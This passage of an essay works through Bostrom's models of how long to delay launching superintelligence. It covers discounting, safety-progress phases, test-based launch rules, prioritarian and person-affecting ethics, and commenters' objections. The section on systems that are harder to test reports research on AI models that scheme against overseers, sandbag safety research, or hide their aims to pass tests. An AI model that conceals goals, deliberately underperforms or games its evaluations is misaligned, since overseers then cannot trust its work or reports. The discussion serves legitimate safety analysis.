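where a higher *γ* means that extra years lose value faster. At *γ* = 0 they don't lose value at all. Bostrom's medium setting is 0.26, taken from studies of how people value length of life. At that setting, doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need about a 60% chance of heads to accept the coin flip. "Constant relative" means that they would need the same 60% whether they had ten years left or a hundred.

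This is fairly mild caution. In the choice between 40 ordinary years and a gamble on 1,400, it lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom adds it to the version with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good. In the 20% case, the best course changes from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years, and in the 50% case the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

The waits Bostrom calculates with this formula are probably somewhat too long. He averages over ordinary deaths before applying the curve, so the person in the model is cautious about dying in the launch but not about dying of cancer while waiting. Someone who is cautious about one risk of death should be cautious about the other too, and counting both would favour earlier launches.

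The formula also gives the first years from now an extremely high value, which produces some odd results. With 50% risk and 0.1% safety progress, the best wait is 1.9 years, during which the risk falls only from 50% to 49.9%. The benefit of waiting is almost entirely that the person enjoys about two more years for certain before taking the gamble. By the same formula, they should wait about 1.7 years even if safety work achieved nothing, although Bostrom's table lists an immediate launch in that case. He also tried a second curve that gives the first years less value, and with that curve it is best to launch immediately at 0.1% progress.

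### The four versions side by side

The next table shows several cases under Bostrom's four versions. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns before it, and the last column gives the probability of catastrophe remaining at launch in the final version.

| Starting risk, yearly progress | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Diminishing value | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
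| 5%, 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | launch now | 4.4 months | 3.9% |
| 20%, 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | launch now | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 20%, 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50%, 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |
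| 80%, 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.2% |

The refinements change the best wait by months when safety work halves the risk every year, and by decades when it removes 1% a year. The speed of safety progress also largely determines the risk at launch. When safety work removes 50% of the risk a year, the risk at launch is about 4%, whether it started at 20% or 80%. At 10% a year it is around 20%, and at 1% it can be well over half. A short recommended wait can therefore mean either that safety work will soon solve most of the problem or that it is too slow to be worth waiting for.

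### Would the launch ever come?

A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post worried that the model leads to endless postponement. Suppose people run it today and the answer is to wait three years. A year later, the people then alive also have 40 years left on average, so when they run it again, the answer is still three years. The same happens every year, so nobody ever launches.

The best wait depends on the current risk as well as life expectancy, so it gets shorter as the risk falls. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A year from now, the risk will be 45% and the best wait 8.4 years. The threshold for launching stays at 18.6% because life expectancy stays the same, and the risk keeps falling until it reaches that threshold. People who rerun the model every year will therefore launch on the date they first planned.

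The launch can still be delayed if the risk stops falling as expected. For example, if developers replaced the system every year with a more capable one that was as dangerous as the old one had been at the start, the best wait would be 9.4 years every time anyone checked. But safety work would then not be making a launch any safer, and people would have to rerun the model with a much lower rate of progress.

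The objection is stronger against the version with diminishing value. A person who waits 1.9 years to enjoy some life before a 50% gamble will face almost the same gamble when the time is up. If they then rerun the model without counting the years they have just enjoyed, they will again get an answer of about 1.9 years. With only 0.1% safety progress a year, this could go on for centuries. They could avoid this by counting their whole life since birth, so that the next two years are not valued as if they were the first two.

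Bostrom describes two ways a delay could become indefinite. One is that people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. He gives the example of someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this. People might likewise agree to launch superintelligence in ten years, decide when the day comes that it is too soon, and postpone again on every later date. The basic model rules this out by assuming that people discount at a constant rate and keep to their plans.

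Delay could also become endless without any such inconsistency. At any given time, the people with influence over the launch might be neither very old nor very sick, and so have good reason to wait for decades. By the time those decades have passed, new people in the same position will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent both kinds of endless delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the date.

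A succession of healthy decision-makers would not be enough to postpone the launch forever. Suppose that whoever is in charge always has a mortality hazard of 0.2% a year. With 10% annual safety progress and no discounting, they would launch once the risk fell to 1.2%, which would take about 35 years from a starting risk of 50%. Each new group inherits the safety work of the last, so one of them will eventually find the risk low enough to launch. The delay would become permanent only if safety progress also stalled before then, or if each new group demanded a lower risk than the one before.

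## Why move fast first and pause at the end?

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety work reduces the risk at the same pace every year. But developers can't launch it yet, and Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. If he is right, a year of waiting at that point reduces the risk by much more than a year of waiting now. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should build AGI quickly, then slow down before releasing it.

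### Two phases

Phase 1 is the time from now until developers are technically able to deploy AGI. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and the launch. During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory and devise methods they hope will carry over to AGI, but they don't know which algorithms and architecture it will use. In Phase 2, they can run the actual system in a confined setting, test its behaviour and use it to help with the research.

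Bostrom expects the easy gains to run out, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts. In 2a, which lasts weeks or months, researchers shape the system, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and build oversight into it. In 2b, they have dealt with the easiest problems but still make fast progress with the help of advanced AI. By 2c, the remaining problems are hard enough to cancel out the advantage of having the system, and progress returns to roughly its Phase 1 pace. In 2d, only fundamental research or a new kind of architecture would help, and progress stays very slow indefinitely.

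He works through eight scenarios. Phase 1 lasts 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and safety progress in Phase 1 and 2c is either 5% or 10% a year. The other rates never change. Here is the scenario with a five-year Phase 1 and the faster rate, for a catastrophe probability that starts at 50%:

| Period | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% |
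| Phase 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 20.6% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% |
| Phase 2d | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

Phase 2a reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year, but it lasts less than four months, so it removes only about 30% of the risk. Phases 2a and 2b together cut the risk nearly in half in 1.3 years. At the Phase 1 rate, the same reduction would take more than six years.

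### How long to pause

Bostrom first assumes that nobody can change the length of Phase 1. He keeps the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years from the last version of the basic model. With these assumptions, the best pause in the five-year scenario above is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, and 3.6 months if it starts at 20%.

Again, the threshold for launching depends on how fast safety work is going. His results imply that it is about 2.5% during 2a, 9% or 10% during 2b, and around 20% during 2c. In the 50% case, the risk at the end of 2a is 20.6%, far above the threshold for 2b, so people should keep waiting. A year later the risk is down to 15.4%. Progress then slows and the threshold rises to around 20%, so they should launch.

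For this reason, many of his answers are the same. Some pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases he calculates. In 32 of those 44, the best pause is exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where 2a, 2b and 2c end. His finding that the best pause usually lasts months or a few years therefore largely follows from his assumption about how long fast progress lasts. If 2b lasted three years instead of one, the best pause in the 50% case would also be about three years.

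### What a negative wait means

Bostrom then lets people shorten Phase 1 as well as choose the pause. He measures the wait from the date when Phase 1 would have ended by default, so a negative wait means launching before that date. In the five-year scenario, a wait of −3.7 years means launching 1.3 years from now. The next table compares the two versions of this scenario:

| Starting risk | Launch if Phase 1 takes 5 years | Risk at launch | Wait listed if people can shorten Phase 1 | Launch | Risk at launch |
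|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | in 5.1 years | 2.5% | −4.7 years | in 0.3 years | 3.5% |
| 20% | in 5.3 years | 8.2% | −3.7 years | in 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| 50% | in 6.3 years | 15.4% | −11.3 months | in 4.1 years | 19.5% |
| 80% | in 8.0 years | 20.6% | 3.0 years | in 8.0 years | 20.6% |

If the risk starts at 20%, the best course is to skip Phase 1 and pause for 1.3 years instead of 3.6 months. This brings the launch forward by four years but adds 2.2 percentage points of risk. The added risk amounts to about 180 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, while four years of ordinary deaths at today's rate would come to about 250 million.

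In the model, the final risk depends on how long researchers work at each rate, not on the order. People who are willing to wait only a few years should therefore wait when progress is fastest, which is after Phase 1.

The recommendation becomes more extreme when Phase 1 is longer. Suppose Phase 1 would take 20 years, with 10% annual progress and a starting risk of 50%. If nobody can speed up Phase 1, people should launch in 20.3 years, when the risk is 4.2%. If they can, they should launch in 4.1 years, when the risk is 19.5%. In the model, speeding up Phase 1 raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 58% to 73%.

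But those figures depend on the model's high death rate. At the real rate of 62 million deaths a year, the chance is about 81% for the later launch and 78% for the earlier one, so hurrying lowers it slightly. The 3% discount rate still gives people a reason to hurry, but that reason is mostly impatience rather than the number of lives saved.

Bostrom also doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, since it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He thinks company leaders or governments may have more choice about the pause, and that a small change to it probably matters more than an equally small change to Phase 1. Whether they could carry out a late pause is a separate problem.

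He also assumes that 2a and 2b bring the same gains however short Phase 1 is. If researchers need years of earlier work to develop the methods they will use on the finished system, rushing through Phase 1 would reduce the later gains.

### Letting tests decide the date

In all these cases, people know how risky the system is and can choose a launch date in advance. In another model, Bostrom assumes that they don't know the risk and have to learn about it from tests. The system starts with one of seven catastrophe probabilities (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%), and people consider each equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before.

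Each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, researchers run a test. If the true risk at that moment is 30%, the system has a 30% chance of failing. They use the result to update their beliefs about which of the seven starting values is correct. About every 18 days, they decide whether to launch or keep waiting, taking into account what future tests might show.

In a scenario with no Phase 1, AGI is available now. The average of the seven probabilities is 50%, and safety work reduces it to 40% by the first test, after about ten weeks. Researchers should then lower their estimate to 24% if the system passes, because safer systems pass more often, and raise it to 64% if it fails. A single pass is weak evidence, and on this schedule researchers run only two tests in the first 1.3 years. A system that started at 80% risk has an 18% chance of passing both.

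In the scenario with a five-year Phase 1 and 10% progress, the average pause is 4.7 months for a system whose risk started at 1% and 5.4 years for one that started at 95%. Nobody knows at the outset how risky their system is, but safer systems usually pass their tests and are deployed early, while more dangerous ones keep failing.

To find out what testing adds, Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for people who have the same initial uncertainty but run no tests:

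| Phase 1 and its yearly progress | Average pause without tests | With tests | Average risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% in 2c) | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| None (10% in 2c) | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 years, 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 years, 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 years, 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
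| 10 years, 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 years, 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 years, 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing lengthens the average pause in four scenarios and shortens it in the other four. With a five-year Phase 1 and 10% progress, testing doubles the average pause and cuts the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%, because people no longer launch the worst systems on a fixed date. In the second scenario, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the average risk. Without tests, people would have to wait 6.3 years to release any system in case it was dangerous, but with tests they can release many of the safer ones sooner.

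Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. It can't make the expected outcome worse in this model because running the tests carries no penalty and people can always ignore the results. Bostrom says the gains are small partly because he made the tests rare and insensitive, and that real tests could also guide safety work.

If decision-makers ignore the test results, they are back to a fixed pause and the benefit disappears. It would be worse if a company launched early when its system passed but refused to delay when it failed. Some launches would then come earlier than the fixed date and none later, so the average risk would be higher than if the company had never tested. A company under commercial pressure could easily behave this way, and each early launch would look like a decision based on evidence.

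### Will safety work really speed up?

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of progress in Phase 2 but no data for the 70% and 25% rates. History gives some support to the general idea. Before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the aims people intend, had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. But this suggests that safety research improves gradually as better models appear, not necessarily that it jumps when AGI arrives.

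There is also recent evidence that AI can speed up alignment research. In 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker AI trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Anthropic suggests that thousands of these agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

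That would be fast enough to produce something like 2a. But the stronger model in the experiment had only about four billion parameters, and The Decoder reported that the improvement vanished in production, so the method may do little for the systems people use.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides better evidence that such gains can carry over. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to prompts that bypass safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced the problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results.

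Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents could tell whether a fix had worked. Anthropic concedes that measuring the success of alignment research in general is "enormously challenging". Bostrom's model uses the probability that a superintelligence kills everyone, and nobody knows how much a better score on a deception benchmark lowers that probability.

The agents also did this work before AGI. If AI is already speeding up safety research, Phase 1 may be more productive than Bostrom assumes, and there is less reason to rush through it. If Phase 1 progress were 25% a year, as fast as in 2b, people in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50% would want to keep about three and a half years of Phase 1, whereas at 10% a year they can skip all of it.

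### Systems that are harder to test

More capable systems could also make safety work harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites an argument that alignment may be harder to automate than other AI research because some of its tasks are "unsafe to verify". Researchers can run the software an AI writes to check whether it's good, but they can't safely give the AI a real opportunity to seize power and see whether it takes it. If people can't judge the results well, AIs doing safety research could quickly produce a lot of mistaken work.

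The AI doing the research might also work against its supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites findings that leading models can scheme, or pursue a goal while hiding it from their overseers. It also cites work on AIs that sandbag research, deliberately doing it worse than they could. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. This matters for Phase 2, which relies on large teams of agents to compress months of safety research into hours.

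Hidden aims would undermine the tests too. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 40% risk of catastrophe fails 40% of the time. If dangerous systems hid their aims well enough to fail only a tenth as often, passing the first test in the example with no Phase 1 would lower the estimated risk from 40% to 39%, rather than to 24%.

Access to the real system may help with this problem. Anthropic has trained models to report behaviours they picked up during fine-tuning, the extra training after a model's main training. The technique also worked on models that had been fine-tuned very differently. But researchers can check such reports only when they already know what the model learned, as they do in an experiment.

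Without the burst, if safety progress stayed at 10% a year throughout the five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would be 3.4 years instead of 1.3. Rushing through Phase 1 would also have no safety benefit, because a year of work would achieve as much before AGI as after it. If progress slowed once AGI existed, people should do as much safety work as possible before building it. The evidence so far supports faster progress on problems that researchers can measure, but it doesn't yet show that progress will also be faster on a system that is trying to pass its tests.

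### If death rates change during the pause

The best pause also depends on how many people die during it. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse. Specialised AI could help more people make bioweapons, control swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics or raise international tensions enough to start a major war. Better medicine would take longer to affect the death rate.

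He calculates what happens if the death rate doubles when Phase 2 begins, and what happens if it falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. These are the best pauses for the scenario with a five-year Phase 1 and 10% progress:

| Death rate during the pause | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% a year | launch now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
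| Stays at 2.5% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with a 1.5% discount rate | 4.6 months | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.8 years |

"Launch now" here means launching at the end of Phase 1. Doubling the death rate has little effect in most of these cases, but Bostrom says a greater increase in danger would shorten the pause more.

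When the death rate falls, the best pause in the 50% case grows from 1.3 years to 6.1, and the risk at launch falls from about 15% to 9%. He nevertheless says the pauses are not dramatically longer. They don't grow further partly because safety progress drops to 2% a year after 6.3 years.

Discounting also limits the effect, because it works like an extra death rate. Cutting the actual rate from 2.5% to 0.07% lowers the total only from 5.5% to about 3.1%. Bostrom finds that even if nobody died, launching without an extremely long delay could still be best.

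A medical advance can affect the decision before it arrives. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that, within five years, medicine will slow age-related decline by 90%. They might then prefer to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as it is over nine or ten years now. Safety work during that time could reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level.

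### Other routes to a longer life

The psychotherapist and writer known on LessWrong as DaystarEld objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom models eight scenarios of safety progress in detail but checks this possibility only at the end. DaystarEld argued that the main results therefore assume its probability is close to zero. Another commenter replied that Bostrom had covered the point by showing how lower death rates lengthen the pause. DaystarEld answered that Bostrom had shown what would follow from a medical breakthrough, but not how likely one is over the next 20 to 40 years.

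The objection is right, and the missing number could matter a lot. For example, in the choice between launching now and never launching, if the average person now alive has a 30% chance of getting the 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence, the break-even risk of catastrophe falls from 97% to 68%. If the chance is 50%, the break-even risk is about 49%.

AI could supply some of this medicine without a full launch. One commenter on Bostrom's post argued that more limited AI could also bring ambitious benefits, so superintelligence isn't the only hope of great progress. If developers can use a confined AGI to speed up safety research, as Bostrom describes in Phase 2, they can presumably also use it to design drugs. Clinical trials would probably take longer than a 1.3-year pause, but promising results could still justify extending the pause, since Bostrom accepts that people should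 adjust their plans once they can foresee a breakthrough.

Other commenters suggested making humans more intelligent, so that better researchers could extend life and make AI safe. This would probably take longer. If it relied on genetic changes to embryos, the children would need about 20 years to grow up, and at today's death rate well over a billion people would die in that time. One commenter doubted that civilisation could get through the decades required without some other catastrophe.

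Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, so it could help people who die before a cure arrives. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning about risky launches also makes a good case for cryonics, which doesn't endanger anyone else. Even a 5% chance of revival into a 1,400-year life would add 70 years to a person's life expectancy, more than the 40 years the average person has left. If the chance of revival were 47%, launching superintelligence at a 50% risk would no longer be worthwhile, at least for people who don't discount the future.

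Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch the best option for people alive today. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that current preservation methods work, and have for decades, but notes that hardly anyone uses them. Cryonics is also less attractive because people could wake up cut off from their former lives. He expects people to accept longevity medicine more readily, but expensive treatments might not reach much of the world, and technical progress has been slow.

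He hopes AI short of superintelligence can speed up this medicine, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible. He pointed out that longer lives would not remove the danger of a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order during the wait. If people could be protected from these as well as from disease, he thinks the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly. He told DaystarEld that he had no numerical estimate to offer.

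## Whose interests should decide the date?

The models so far average over everyone now alive and give one best launch date. But people differ in how likely they are to die during the wait and in how much they could gain from a launch. In the basic model, waiting benefits a person only while the risk is above a threshold that depends on their own death rate. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the threshold is about 32% for someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, roughly the rate at age 80 in rich countries. For a patient with a life expectancy of one year, it is 90%.

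A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should be much more patient. Their death rate is already as low as the one Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by delaying it until they start to age. If the risk starts at 20%, their best wait is about 27 years. By then they are in their late forties, their yearly death rate is around 0.2%, and the risk has fallen to 1.2%. DaystarEld complained that the paper is written from the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. That complaint is unfair, because the model averages over all ages, but the eight-month wait that the basic model gives for the same starting risk does suit the old far better than the young.

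People with hard lives also have more to gain. With a 3% discount rate, someone who expects life to be no better after a launch should accept a risk of up to 15%, while someone who expects it to become ten times as good should accept up to 32%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Bostrom finds that poor people have fewer years left to live, on average, than rich people, and so less time to wait for superintelligence. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is much smaller because so many people in poor countries are young.

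### Extra weight for the worse off

Many economists and philosophers think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism shortens the optimal delay before launching superintelligence, because the people who would get extra weight are largely those who gain from an early launch, such as the old and the sick, who can't wait for the odds to improve.

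Giving priority to the worse off is separate from the diminishing value of extra years in his earlier models. He compares it to giving away $100. A poor person will usually get more out of the money than a rich one. But even if a rich person without cash needs it just as much for a taxi home, a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

He doesn't calculate how much the wait would shrink, but a simple example gives some idea. Suppose a tenth of the population has a yearly death rate of 5% and everyone else 0.3%. The average is 0.77%, close to the actual global rate. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait is about 11 years. If each person in the high-risk tenth counts double, the weighted average rises to 1.15% and the best wait falls to about seven years, provided the mix of people stays the same.

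How much extra weight the old should get depends on what makes a person badly off. If it is having few years left, the old get more weight and the launch should come sooner, but if it is having lived only a few years so far, the young get more weight and it should come later. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and the only dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less time.

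He thinks the total length of a person's life is a better measure, since it treats these two patients equally. In rich countries, people now about 80 will probably have the shortest total lives of anyone now alive, because children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. Older people would therefore get more weight on balance, which again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because many children die very young.

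All of these weights depend on how people would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead weight people by how badly off they end up. If a launch fails, a 10-year-old dies after one of the shortest lives in the population. Giving priority to people with short lives is then a reason for caution and could cancel out the case for hurrying.

### Is a life full at seventy?

Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but years beyond that add little. This view would make the best wait significantly longer, because most of the 1,400 years after a successful launch would have hardly any value. The young would also have the most to lose, since a failed launch could stop them reaching 70, and a prioritarian would give them extra weight for that reason.

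The basic model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a launch makes life twice as good but adds no years worth having, so the average person still has 40. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the threshold for launching is a 9.6% risk and the best wait is seven years. If the full 1,400 years count, the best wait is about six months.

Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses age with what usually comes with it. Many old people today live with several illnesses, pain, loneliness and the sense of being a burden, so more years like that may understandably have limited appeal. But he is imagining a world where people regain their youth and can expect their friends and family to live on with them. He sees no reason why more years there should lose their value just because someone has already lived 70.

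He also cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people making decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance. Patients still alive a year later would give up even less.

The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, even in poor health. But it doesn't show that they want centuries more, and people so reluctant to lose a month might also hesitate to risk the whole year on a launch. The launch does offer them better health and more time at once, which the researchers didn't.

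Bostrom distinguishes the full cup from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, while the cup would still be full at 70. His case against the full cup does little to weaken the fair innings argument, because someone can agree that an 80-year-old would enjoy another century and still think it is worse to risk the life of a ten-year-old.

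### Why "Astronomical Waste" put safety first

None of these calculations includes people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians who count them should care far more about safety than speed. There also seems to be a reason to hurry, because advanced technology could let a very large number of people live happy lives across the accessible universe, and every year of delay means a great many of those lives never happen.

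But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of that time. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles the universe, rather than the pace of technology.

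Bostrom wrote that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept "a modified version" of this conclusion. If nobody now alive would live to enjoy that future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He considered this a huge disaster, but on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. If life extension might let some of them see that future, they would have far more to lose from extinction. They would also have a reason to hurry, because they could benefit only if they survived until then. The 2026 paper works out this possibility in detail, so the two papers are more consistent than their conclusions suggest.

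### Two views, nearly one formula

Most earlier work on timing, including several economists' models, took the impersonal view. Bostrom cites a particularly simple model that the researcher Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder assumes that humanity faces a constant yearly risk *r* of extinction from causes other than superintelligence, such as nuclear war or bioweapons. In his model, people can build superintelligence whenever they like. If it is aligned, it protects humanity from every later danger, and if it isn't, everyone dies. The only aim is to maximize humanity's chance of reaching the safe outcome.

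In the terms of Bostrom's cliff and bridge, *r* is the state risk and the launch is the step risk. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so its overall chance is

*W*(*t*) = *e*^(−*rt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

If safety work reduces *P* at rate *k*, a little more waiting gains *kP* and costs *r*(1 − *P*). They are equal at the threshold

*P** = *r*/(*r* + *k*).

The threshold in Bostrom's basic model is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). The two formulas are the same if extinction risk replaces the death rate and a successful launch removes the danger completely, so that *m*₁ is zero. People who take the person-affecting view and those who take the impersonal view can therefore agree on the structure of the problem. They disagree about which danger to count during the wait. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, while the yearly risk of human extinction is presumably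 much lower.

Nobody knows what the background risk of extinction is. The next table uses 0.1% a year purely as an illustration, with a starting risk from AI of 20%:

| Yearly safety progress | Best wait with 2.5% mortality | Risk at launch | Best wait with 0.1% extinction risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 20% | 79 years | 9.0% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 29 years | 0.9% |
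| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 7.1 years | 0.14% |

With 10% progress, waiting 29 years instead of eight months raises humanity's chance of survival from about 81% to 96%. About 1.8 billion people would die in that time at today's rate. Those deaths don't count in Binder's model, because its only objective is humanity's survival.

The wait depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk is 1% a year, the wait falls from 29 years to eight, and at 0.01% it rises to 51. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival could still want an early launch if they thought the world was very dangerous without superintelligence. In Binder's model, as long as the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because humanity is certain to die out if they never do.

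Binder also points out that governments and other groups care about their own survival as well as humanity's. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch superintelligence at an extinction risk of up to 8.7%, while the threshold for humanity is 0.9%. If someone publishes a safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 6%, this government would launch at once, even though humanity would do better to wait. The technique could then make extinction more likely, at least if other countries would otherwise have had time to stop the launch.

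### If the danger never ends

Binder and the 2003 paper both assume that humanity can reach a state of lasting safety. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* describes a challenge to this assumption. If every century carries a high risk of extinction, later centuries are less likely to happen, so surviving this one is worth less. Reducing the risk is therefore overwhelmingly valuable only if the dangerous period eventually ends. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years, not billions. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million.

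This weakens the claim that safety outweighs every other concern, but it doesn't favour an earlier launch. Suppose people want humanity to last as long as possible, and a successful launch only halves the background risk, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. The threshold then has the same form as Bostrom's, with the remaining risk in place of *m*₁. In the case with 10% progress, the best wait grows from 29 years to 36, because a launch that leaves some danger is less worth the risk.

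### Giving up a tenth of a lifetime

Few people care only about their own lifespan or only about humanity's. A commenter on Bostrom's post considered a case between these extremes, in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The commenter found the best launch date in the basic model, then delayed the launch until life expectancy had fallen by 10%.

With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Across the cases in Bostrom's first table of waiting times, every launch comes at least four years later, and many come 10 to 20 years later. When the commenter raises the sacrifice to half of life expectancy, every launch comes at least 28 years later. People facing a starting risk of 20% or less can still expect more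 than 550 years of life.

The commenter called the method crude. It fixes how much people give up regardless of what they gain, so it lengthens the wait even when safety work achieves nothing and, as the commenter noted, the sacrifice would be pointless. A tenth of a lifetime is also more than it sounds. In the 20% case, a person gives up about 112 years to lower the risk of extinction by 12 percentage points, which is worth doing only if they value humanity's survival at least as much as roughly 900 years of their own life.

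But at realistic death rates, the best wait in this case is already about nine to 11 years for people who think only of themselves, so they would sacrifice very little. The two moral views still differ widely, since the illustration above gives 29 years, but much of the difference between eight months and 11 years comes from the basic model's high death rate rather than from ethics.

### Is the view indifferent to extinction?

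Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself, arguing that it makes people indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive lives out their life happily. He is confident that almost all politicians, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise led happy lives. In Bostrom's models this would count as no loss, because it would not shorten any existing person's life.

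Habryka also asked what earlier generations would have done if they had reasoned this way. Suppose people in 1800, with 40 years left on average, had a scheme with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Under the simplest model they should accept, because the average outcome is 70 years. With a 3% discount rate they should refuse this scheme but accept one with the same payoff and up to a 44% chance of killing everyone. Most people alive today would probably be glad that nobody in 1800 took a gamble like that, and people born in 2200 could be glad if we don't take one either.

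Bostrom, who doesn't claim that the view is correct, replied that it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines delegates for each theory bargaining with one another. He also said that real governments use an even narrower standard, since they care little about people in other countries. He thinks they act more as if they were trying to benefit current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people now alive, and often leave large debts to later generations.

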